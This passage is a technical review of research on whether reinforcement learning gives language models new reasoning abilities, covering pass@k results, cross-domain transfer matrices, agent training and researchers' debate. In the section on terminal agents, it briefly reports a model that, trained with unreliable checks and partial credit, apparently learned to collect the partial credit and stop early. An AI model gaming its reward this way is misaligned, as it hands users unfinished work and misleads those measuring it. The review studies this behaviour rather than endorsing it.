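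The success rate on B could fall to zero because the same weights handle both problems. About 94% of groups of eight answers to A include both right and wrong ones, compared with 8% for B. Training therefore mostly strengthens whatever works on A, which may make the model less likely to use the unusual approach that occasionally worked on B.

### Better scores on fewer problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics, programming and mathematics with pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts at some of the competition problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On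 one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training. The new problems in the table came from the same collection as the training problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
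| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. Much of this improvement therefore did not carry over even to similar problems.

The loss at 256 attempts is small and doesn't always happen. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, apparently after about 150 steps, and models trained with three of them had a slightly higher pass@256 on the new problems than the base model. Their results are stronger evidence that this training makes few additional problems solvable than that it makes many others unsolvable.

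A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them, though this check used only two problems.

Reinforcement learning led AlphaZero to strategies that its network did not start with. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves. A model that wrote random words would practically never solve an equation, so a language model needs pretraining to get any reward. But pretraining also determines which answers the model is likely to try, and the model seldom discovers a method that it almost never tries.

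Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score at every value of k.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If base models guess more widely than trained models, pass@k will overstate the base models' reasoning ability.

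Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on AIME problems that the models rarely solved, to check whether it was valid. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four. On easier school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23.

One base-model answer printed as correct shows how hard it is to judge such reasoning. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of the items it names. The model adds up the owners of each item and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but the solution isn't correct either.

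Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern, because it also appeared in programming, where a wrong program almost never passes every test.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning extends the set of problems a model can solve.

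Long training runs are difficult because a model often settles early into a narrow range of answers. The answers in a group then become so alike that they all succeed or all fail, and the model stops learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), also from Nvidia, describes several remedies. The team made the model's choice of words more random during training and let unlikely words gain more probability in each update. They also penalised the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the penalty would not stop progress.

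One team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems, using about 16,000 GPU hours. Its pass@1, the rate at which it solves problems in a single attempt, improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These are large gains for such a small model, but pass@1 alone can't show whether it learned to solve new problems or only ones it could already solve given more attempts. The team also skipped problems that the model always or never solved, so the hardest ones contributed nothing unless training on others made them solvable.

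Cai and colleagues give the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it solves rarely or never. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the original model trains on these solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. They repeat the procedure three times. Even a small improvement from this training can matter, because raising the success rate on a problem from 0 to 1% gives a group of eight attempts an 8% chance of containing a success.

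They tried this with five models on two years of AIME problems and a broader mathematics benchmark. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After training with this method, the models could solve 226 of these, but they no longer solved 38 that they had solved before.

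So training that includes reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves, but the model may have learned the new methods from the teacher. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

Some of the paper's figures also look odd. One starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, writes long chains of reasoning, but its pass@1 on the broader benchmark was only 15.2%, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A limit on answer length could explain the low score by cutting the model off before it finished, but the paper doesn't state a limit. For another model, one table gives a pass@1 of 63.9% after training, while a second gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as pass@2. These discrepancies make the size of the improvement less certain than its direction.

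### Finishing, reliability and reach

Answer length can distort an ordinary comparison too. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers within the length limit and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. If training only teaches it to be brief, so that it finishes 90% and still gets half of those right, its score rises to 45%.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates such effects in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each one had received reinforcement learning on top of a model that already wrote out long reasoning. Yang gave every model eight attempts at each problem and split the change in pass@1 into three parts:

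- finishing, which is answering before the limit;
- reliability, which is being right more often once finished;
- reach, which is solving problems for which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got all of them wrong. Yang subtracts the same quantity with the two models swapped, since each will solve a few problems by chance that the other misses.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. The starting models often needed only more tokens. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, their score rose from 44% to 80% when Yang allowed 64,000 tokens. The trained models had scored 68% at the 4,000-token limit.

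Sixteen of the trained models had learned under limits their starting models could already meet. All sixteen became more reliable on physics problems, by about 3 points on average. To find the steps that made the difference, Yang used a language model to compare right and wrong solutions to a sample of these problems. It identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a wrong solution but had not followed it through.

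Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Only five held up after further attempts by the starting model and a closer reading. Eight failed attempts is a low bar for calling a problem out of reach, so it is notable that so few cases held up.

The method may still miss some real gains, because it counts a problem towards reach only if the starting model finished all eight attempts. Between a tenth and a third of the improvement came from problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes left unfinished. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right. One of the 20 models was ProRL v2, a later version of Nvidia's long-trained model. Its reach would rise to 6.7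 points if these unfinished problems counted as unsolved. ProRL v2 also produced two of the five solutions that held up, so Yang's results do not rule out a benefit from longer training.

The main set of physics problems left little room for reach because Yang had kept only those that one starting model could sometimes solve. A harder set without this filter gave a similar result, with reach of at most 1.8 points. All the starting models could also already reason at length, often because of distillation, so the study provides little evidence about reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

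Yang tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model new knowledge by giving it hints and a teacher's solutions during a short training run. These changed the model's behaviour during training but did not clearly improve its results on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues had better results, possibly because they trained for longer and chose problems close to the limit of each model's ability.

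### When an ability is new

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing at random would write any solution, given enough attempts. Saying that a base model "could already" solve a problem therefore means little without a practical limit on attempts.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, and it would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Someone who needs a correct answer on the first attempt would still say the trained model can do something the base model can't.

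A better sign of a new ability is success on problems that the model did not practise and that the base model does not solve in any practical number of attempts. Researchers can look for this with problems that combine known skills, checking beforehand that the model has each skill and withholding some of the combinations from training.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used operations on strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a string and g might double its last letter, so applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tacc". The model first learned the single operations. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not teach it to combine them, but reinforcement learning on combinations of two did. The model could then combine more than two, which it had not practised. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already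 knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the text of the same data had none of these effects.

In a post about this work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k pattern holds only for tasks where the base model already does well when given many attempts. Such tasks leave little room for a trained model to show anything new. This is a good objection to the general claim that reinforcement learning never adds abilities, but it doesn't explain Yang's result on problems that the starting models got wrong in all eight attempts.

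Other experiments suggest that a model must already be able to combine skills a little before reinforcement learning can help. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. If the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains, reinforcement learning improved its results on chains of three to five problems. Without those examples, the model made no progress, although it could solve each problem separately.

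The difference from Yuan and colleagues may come from where training began. They started with combinations of two, whereas the algebra models went straight to chains of at least three. If a model almost never gets through a chain, nearly all its groups fail and it has little to learn from. The results in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On combinations of four string operations, the model stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the ability came from supervised training on combinations, which brought the model to about 40%. Reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50% with half as much training text.

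Practising skills separately is rarely enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but that these gains did not reliably carry over to problems requiring two skills at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with programming tasks about data structures. Practising combinations seems to help with ordinary mathematics as well as artificial strings. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models that trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three.

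Combining operations is still much easier than finding a far analogy. The string problems specify which operations to use and in what order, so the model doesn't have to work out which of its skills are relevant. *OMEGA* included a harder test, with problems that needed a different strategy from the one the model had practised. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the kind of problem the model had practised, but accuracy on those that needed a different strategy stayed near zero in most settings. That result dates from June 2025, and outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on a system like GPT-6 Astra without access to the version from before reinforcement learning.

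## How far reinforcement-learning gains reach beyond the training domain

The *OMEGA* problems that required a different strategy were still mathematics problems. Researchers have also trained models on one subject and tested them on another, for example to see whether training in mathematics improves conversation.

### How a transfer matrix works

A transfer matrix collects the results of many such tests. Researchers train a separate copy of a model on each domain and test every copy on all the domains. They also test the original model, because each entry in the matrix is a difference:

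Δ(s, t) = score on t after training on s − score on t before training

Each row gives the effects of one kind of training, and each column gives the changes in one test score. On the diagonal, s and t are the same domain. Off the diagonal, a positive number is transfer and a negative number is negative transfer.

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) made a matrix for a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. They trained the model on visual puzzles that a program generates and marks. They kept two kinds of puzzle in each category out of training and tested the model on those, so even the diagonal measures performance on unfamiliar puzzles.

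| Change in score, points | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Trained on Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Trained on Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Trained on Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Trained on Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
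| Trained on Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Geometry training lowered three of the other scores and raised two. The answer to many geometry puzzles is a single quantity, such as the size of the smallest circle around some points, and Meng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to read answers directly from the picture. This would hurt its performance on algorithmic puzzles, which need step-by-step simulation. The explanation is plausible, but a loss of 1.1 points is small.

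They rank Cognition, which includes mental rotation and pattern completion, as the source that transfers most widely. But their measure adds up the positive entries in a row, including the diagonal one, and ignores losses. If we add up all the off-diagonal entries instead, Algorithms comes first with 27.8 points and Cognition fifth with 16.4. This sum slightly disadvantages Cognition, because it leaves out Cognition's own column, which is the easiest to improve. Geometry comes last on both measures.

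Transfer between two domains can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Logic training raised the Cognition score by 11.0 points, while Cognition training raised the Logic score by 5.8. Meng and colleagues infer that some skills are prerequisites for others. However, training on other categories raised Cognition by 9.7 points on average and Logic by 7.8, so about a third of the difference arises because Cognition is easier to improve.

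In three of the six columns, training on another category helped more than training on the category itself. Part of the improvement may therefore come from something that any of this training would teach, such as how to set out an answer.

The effects were larger in games that take many moves. On FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, the model scored 0.3 before training and 45.3 after training only on Minesweeper. Training on FrozenLake itself raised that score to 97.7 but lowered the score on 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles, from 0.2 to −2.5. Meng and colleagues think the model had learned to make cautious local moves, which is the wrong approach in 2048 because every tile shifts at once.

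### Mathematics, tables and conversation

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar matrix for text. Their six domains were mathematics, programming, logic, science, questions about tables, and simulation, in which the model works out a program's input or output without running it. Training on 1,000 table questions raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 points for 1,000 maths problems. Mathematics was among the weakest sources of transfer overall, although developers rely on it heavily for this kind of training.

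To see why, Yang and colleagues compared gradients. The gradient g for a domain is a list of numbers that tells the training procedure how to change each weight. A small step of size η that reduces the loss (the quantity training tries to lower) on domain A changes the loss on domain B as follows:

L_B(θ − η g_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η (g_A · g_B)

If g_A is (3, 1) and g_B is (1, 2), their dot product is 5, and a step of 0.01 lowers the loss on B by about 0.05. If g_B is (−1, 2) instead, the dot product is −1, and the same step raises the loss on B by about 0.01.

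The gradients for mathematics and programming aligned weakly with those for the other domains and often opposed them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. When a model has already been trained on a vast amount of mathematics and code, further training on them may mostly improve skills specific to those subjects.

The product g_A · g_B is the same in both directions, so, like the domain-adaptation bound, it can't explain lopsided transfer. It is still useful for choosing training data. When Yang and colleagues used it to favor domains that help the others, a small Qwen model's average score rose to 33.9%, compared with 31.8% when they chose domains at random. A small Llama model improved by the same amount. Both models trained on less mathematics and programming, yet most of their scores in those subjects also rose.

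Conversation is further from mathematics than table questions are, and a program can't check a conversational reply against an answer key. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from either mathematics or conversation. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a reply without seeing the correct answer. The last two rows of the table are for supervised training on 5,000 written examples.

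| Score, % | MATH500 | AIME | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, answers checked | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Maths, supervised | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| Chat, supervised | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |

Chat training improved the MATH500 score about as much as maths training did, but maths training improved conversation less than half as much as chat training did. Changing the reward on the maths prompts made little difference to conversation, so most of the gap in conversation came from the prompts.

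Chat and mathematics are fairly close as training domains here, because the chat prompts cover many subjects and, as Yin and colleagues suggest, the reward model may partly recognise correct reasoning. The reward model also had 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the model being trained, so some of the mathematical improvement may have come from being scored by a larger model.

Programming scores rose by about 24 points with either kind of prompt, although the maths prompts contained almost no programming. A base model has had little practice answering in the expected format, and any of this training might provide that practice. When Yin and colleagues tested this explanation on MATH500, the share of answers with correct reasoning but the wrong format fell from 1.8% to under 1%, while the share with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Formatting therefore explains little of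 the improvement in mathematics, though it could matter more in programming.

### Opposite results from the same problems

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at every other task.

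Gemma started with training in following instructions, while Qwen started as a base model. Gemma therefore had less to gain from general practice at answering questions, and may have had more existing ability to lose.

Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on strategies. Let M be the strategies that would solve a new problem and S the ones that training favored on similar problems. In their simplified model, long training makes the network choose only from S, while keeping its original preferences among those strategies. If π₀ gives the original probabilities, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

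π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which training favors algebra and diagrams but the new problem needs algebra or trial and error.

| Strategy | Favored by training | Works here | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | yes | yes | 30% | 20% |
| Diagram | yes | no | 10% | 10% |
| Trial and error | no | yes | 10% | 60% |
| Guessing | no | no | 50% | 10% |

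Before training, model A uses a working strategy 40% of the time and model B 80%. After training, A uses one 75% of the time (30/40) and B 67% (20/30). A improved because training removed its guesses, while B got worse because the same training removed its best method.

To look for such changes in Qwen, Cheng and colleagues compared the model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, because the base model may use them too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers. The comparison covered only Qwen, so whether lost strategies explain Gemma's results is still unknown.

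### Compared with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce written solutions. Cheng and colleagues argue that it strengthens only the strategies in those solutions, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that earns the reward. This would make supervised fine-tuning more likely than reinforcement learning to damage other abilities.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning transferred to other domains better than supervised training did. But they also surveyed more than 20 publicly available models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere.

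The effect of training on solutions also depends on which model wrote them. Cheng and colleagues trained both their models on 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every task outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on many but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. On one difficult science test, Qwen beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning. The solutions came from a model related to Qwen, so training on them probably changed its existing behaviour less.

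In Yin and colleagues' experiment, supervised training on maths solutions lowered the MATH500 score by nearly 6 points and a science score from 43.4% to 10.1%. Yet it raised the AIME score slightly more than reinforcement learning did. The training set was small, at five thousand examples, and the result may reflect those particular solutions as much as the method.

### Agents that work through a job

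A terminal agent is a language model that does tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the results. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-8B on recorded examples of such work. They then used reinforcement learning to train versions of it on two, four, six or eight task categories, and tested each version on all eight.

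The model solved 32.3% of the test tasks before reinforcement learning, 49.2% after training only on debugging and system administration, and 53.9% after training on all eight categories. The model trained on two categories also improved from 29.2% to 47.7% on data tasks and from 21.9% to 46.9% on security tasks, neither of which was included in that training. Scores for individual categories are less reliable than the total. The text-task scores of 44.4% and 55.6%, for example, are consistent with a set of only nine tasks, where one more success adds 11 percentage points.

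This is fairly near transfer, because the practised and unpractised tasks came from the same synthetic collection and used the same tools. On four outside benchmarks, Yao and colleagues' complete training method raised the average score from 12.5% to 19.4%. This 6.9-point gain is smaller than the 21.5-point gain on their own test tasks, though the outside tasks were also harder.

Yao and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes habits, such as checking results or abandoning an approach that isn't working. After training, the model used roughly the same skills overall but combined them differently on particular tasks. Its habits also predicted success better than the skills it used, but this doesn't necessarily mean they caused it. When Yao and colleagues rewarded the model for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often without solving more tasks, though penalising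 repeated actions did help.

In another of their experiments, the checks on the training tasks were unreliable, and the reward gave credit for partly finished work. A model that had earlier seen only a narrow range of examples scored higher on tasks like those it practised but lower on other tasks. It had apparently learned to collect the partial credit and stop early.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) also gave partial credit. The reward was the share of requested checks that the agent passed, but it fell to zero if the agent broke anything in the software that had worked before. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks and then tested it on six outside benchmarks.

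| Benchmark | Tasks | Before, % | After, % | Main difference from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | larger additions to software |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | different harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | harder tasks, open internet |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 |
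| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | jobs lasting hours, different harness |

Scores on the six benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points. All six involve programming or closely related computer work, so the gains are mostly near transfer, although SWE-Marathon's tasks are much longer than anything in training.

Before training, the model's failures on DeepSWE were often near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, the model was asked to attach two functions to an object. It wrote both but put them elsewhere in the program, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model attached them to the object.

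When an answer must meet every requirement, a small improvement in reliability can raise the score a lot, as it can on a problem that takes many steps. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned better working habits but little new knowledge of the subject. They reached this conclusion by examining tasks that only the trained model solved, which makes the habits look more decisive than a random sample might.

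Each score also comes from a single run, except for two baselines, which are publicly reported scores. On DeepSWE, the public score was 31.0%, while the researchers' own run of the untrained model scored 26.5%. The researchers work for Surge AI, whose task collections they used for training. Still, according to a test that combined the independent benchmarks, chance would very rarely produce such an improvement.

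The result on SWE-Marathon is the least certain, because its 20-point gain means completing five of 20 jobs instead of one. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove guarantees for new problems from the training distribution, but for a different domain they need a labelled sample from that domain. The guarantee then depends mainly on the number of test tasks, m. By a standard inequality, if the tasks are a random sample, the true score is at most √(ln 20 / (2m)) below the measured one, with 95% confidence. The margin is 4.5 points for 731 tasks and 27 points for 20. This bound is cautious, but a test with 20 tasks can still establish little by itself.

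Mehta and colleagues describe earlier work by the same group in which gains from training reached a more distant domain. Training a model on long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Office work and programming share little subject matter, but both require an agent to keep track of instructions and use several tools.

Robotics offers less evidence about reinforcement learning. *Qwen-VLA* (Qwen team, 2026) describes a model that controls several kinds of robot and is trained in four stages, the last of which is reinforcement learning. The paper reports a success rate of 97.9% on LIBERO, a benchmark of handling objects, and 26.6% on DOMINO, where the objects are in motion and the model had no specific training. These headline scores don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier stages.

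### Random rewards and familiar tests

A model's score can rise after reinforcement learning even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not benefit from such uninformative rewards.

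The random rewards could not have taught Qwen which answers were correct. Shao and colleagues argue that the gains arose because the training method limits each update in a way that favors words the model is already likely to write. Qwen often reasoned by writing computer code, which worked well for it, and training raised the share of such answers from 65% to more than 90%.

This makes a transfer matrix harder to interpret. If training on tables raises a simulation score, the model may have learned something from the tables, or the training may have strengthened a habit it already had. Researchers could check by training another copy on the same table questions with random rewards and subtracting that copy's improvement from the original gain. Neither Meng and colleagues' matrix nor Yang and colleagues' includes this control. The risk is probably greatest for Qwen models, which many of these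 studies use, although Shao and colleagues' result comes from an older Qwen model.

Models may already be familiar with public benchmarks, a separate problem that also complicates the ARC-AGI scores. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning removes part of the effect of this familiarity, since both versions had the same pretraining. But if reinforcement learning makes a model better at using memorized solutions, the improvement will still look like transfer.

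Mehta and colleagues reduced this risk by including benchmarks released after they had collected their training tasks. They checked all 1,700 tasks for overlap with the benchmarks and found none. The improvement was still statistically significant on the three independent sets of newer tasks. This makes copied questions an unlikely explanation, but much of the training used the formats of well-known coding benchmarks.

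Private questions are a stronger test if they are as difficult as the public ones. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's score by 15 points on public questions and by 5 on private ones. About 10 points of the public improvement may come from familiarity with the public questions. The remaining 5 could still reflect practice with the same type of question, as with the semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3.

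## Whether more and wider training tasks would supply the missing abilities

A company that finds its model weak at some kind of work can build training tasks for it. AI companies now do this on a large scale, but several well-known researchers doubt that it will produce the abilities in dispute. Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reward training improves a model mainly on the kinds of task it covers.
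2. The world keeps producing kinds of task that nobody covered.
3. Covering more kinds of task does not by itself make a model quick to learn new ones.
4. So scaling up reinforcement learning does not yet give models fluid reasoning.

The claim about learning speed matters most, because if wide training made a model a quick learner, gaps in its training would do little harm. People also meet tasks they were never taught, and they cope by learning them. The argument also holds only if pretraining has not already given the model fluid reasoning.

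### Practice aimed at the tests

In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He described a programming assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first, even though the same models did very well on difficult tests. He suspects that companies take ideas for training tasks from the public tests because they want good scores when they release a model.

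Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks models are like the first. But a student who needs only 100 hours is probably more talented, which would explain her better career. The comparison doesn't show that the first student's long practice was useless for other work, or what would have happened if he had practised a hundred different subjects.

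Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, went further in September 2025, telling Patel, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He argued that training finds a solution to the problems it is given, but if several solutions exist, nothing in the method favors one that will also work elsewhere. When a system does generalize well, Sutton says, it is because researchers tinkered with it until it did. The CoinRun agent fits his account of training, since running right and seeking the coin both solved its training levels, and it learned to run right.

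Sutton's "anywhere" is too strong, since training on questions about tables improved a model's simulation of computer programs, and training on office tasks improved its programming. He responds to such examples by saying that nobody knows what a language model has already seen, which is a fair warning. He also argues that if only one method solves a whole class of problems, finding it doesn't count as generalizing. This second argument makes his claim hard to test, because he could use it to explain away almost any success in mathematics.

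Some people who want much more reinforcement learning accept the premise as a description of current training. They expect wider training to change it.

### A world too large to cover

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed believe the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. They call this the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients like and how a particular office works, and nobody could have taught her all of this in advance.

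In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed said that before anyone could generate training data for a drone that navigates by echolocation, experts would have to work out what good data looked like. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulations and keep correcting them when they fail to match real roads.

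New kinds of task will almost certainly keep appearing, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that this does not matter much. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that pretraining was never meant to cover every combination of words, yet models trained on enough text could handle combinations they had not seen. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way, so that models could handle new kinds of task without having trained on them.

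### Stored programs and new ones

Training on more tasks might not help a model learn new ones if a trained network is a static database, as Chollet describes it in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. On this view, a language model stores millions of small text-processing programs as it learns to predict web text. If someone asks it to explain list sorting like a pirate, it retrieves one program for sorting and another for the style. Extra training tasks would add programs to the store but would not enable the model to write a new one when none of them fits.

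In one of his examples, early versions of ChatGPT, when asked whether 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, answered that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to a common trick question with equal weights. He also imagines training a network to land a rocket on the moon. The network might need millions of trial launches, whereas engineers can use physics to succeed in one or a few.

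The argument relies too heavily on a model's weights staying fixed after training. AdA's weights were also fixed, yet it worked out the hidden rules of new tasks using its memory. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a language model can add to its own text, and so can in principle carry out any algorithm before answering. Similarly, a computer chip has a fixed set of instructions but can run programs written after it was made. It is still unclear how well a model can build a new program from its stored ones.

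Chollet also wrote that a language model is helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. The scores near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against this, unless the companies had trained their models on very similar games. His book mainly criticises making models larger and training them on more data, but he was much more impressed by the reasoning model o3.

Sutskever offers a different argument that people probably have a better way of learning than models, and not just more built-in knowledge. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but evolution may have supplied much of the necessary vision and movement. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them in the same way, yet people learn them reliably from far fewer examples than a model needs. The argument is suggestive, although mathematics may use older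 abilities, such as keeping track of objects and places.

### The comparison with GPT-3

Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a language model and then trained it again for each task. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict a similar change in reinforcement learning (RL). They work at Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which are training tasks and the software that runs and scores them. They agree that current RL produces brittle abilities, but expect training on thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

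They propose to get many of these tasks from existing software. A model receives a detailed description of a program and has to write a copy that behaves identically, and the training software checks whether the copy does. To succeed on a long program, the model has to read carefully, notice its own mistakes and keep working for a long time.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom need exact copies of programs. They also doubt that such training would make a model good at management or at planning outside software. This is a serious limitation if models generalize because their training is varied. A million copied programs might be less varied than they sound. AdA had 25 billion training tasks, but they all had the same controls and physics.

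Amodei bases his version on OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalized poorly to other writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad collection of web pages and generalized much better. It could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices that it had not seen before. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei expects generalization to improve as the range of tasks widens.

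Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models particular products, such as Slack, if models will soon learn such things on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic aims to collect enough variety for the model to generalize, not to teach it every skill.

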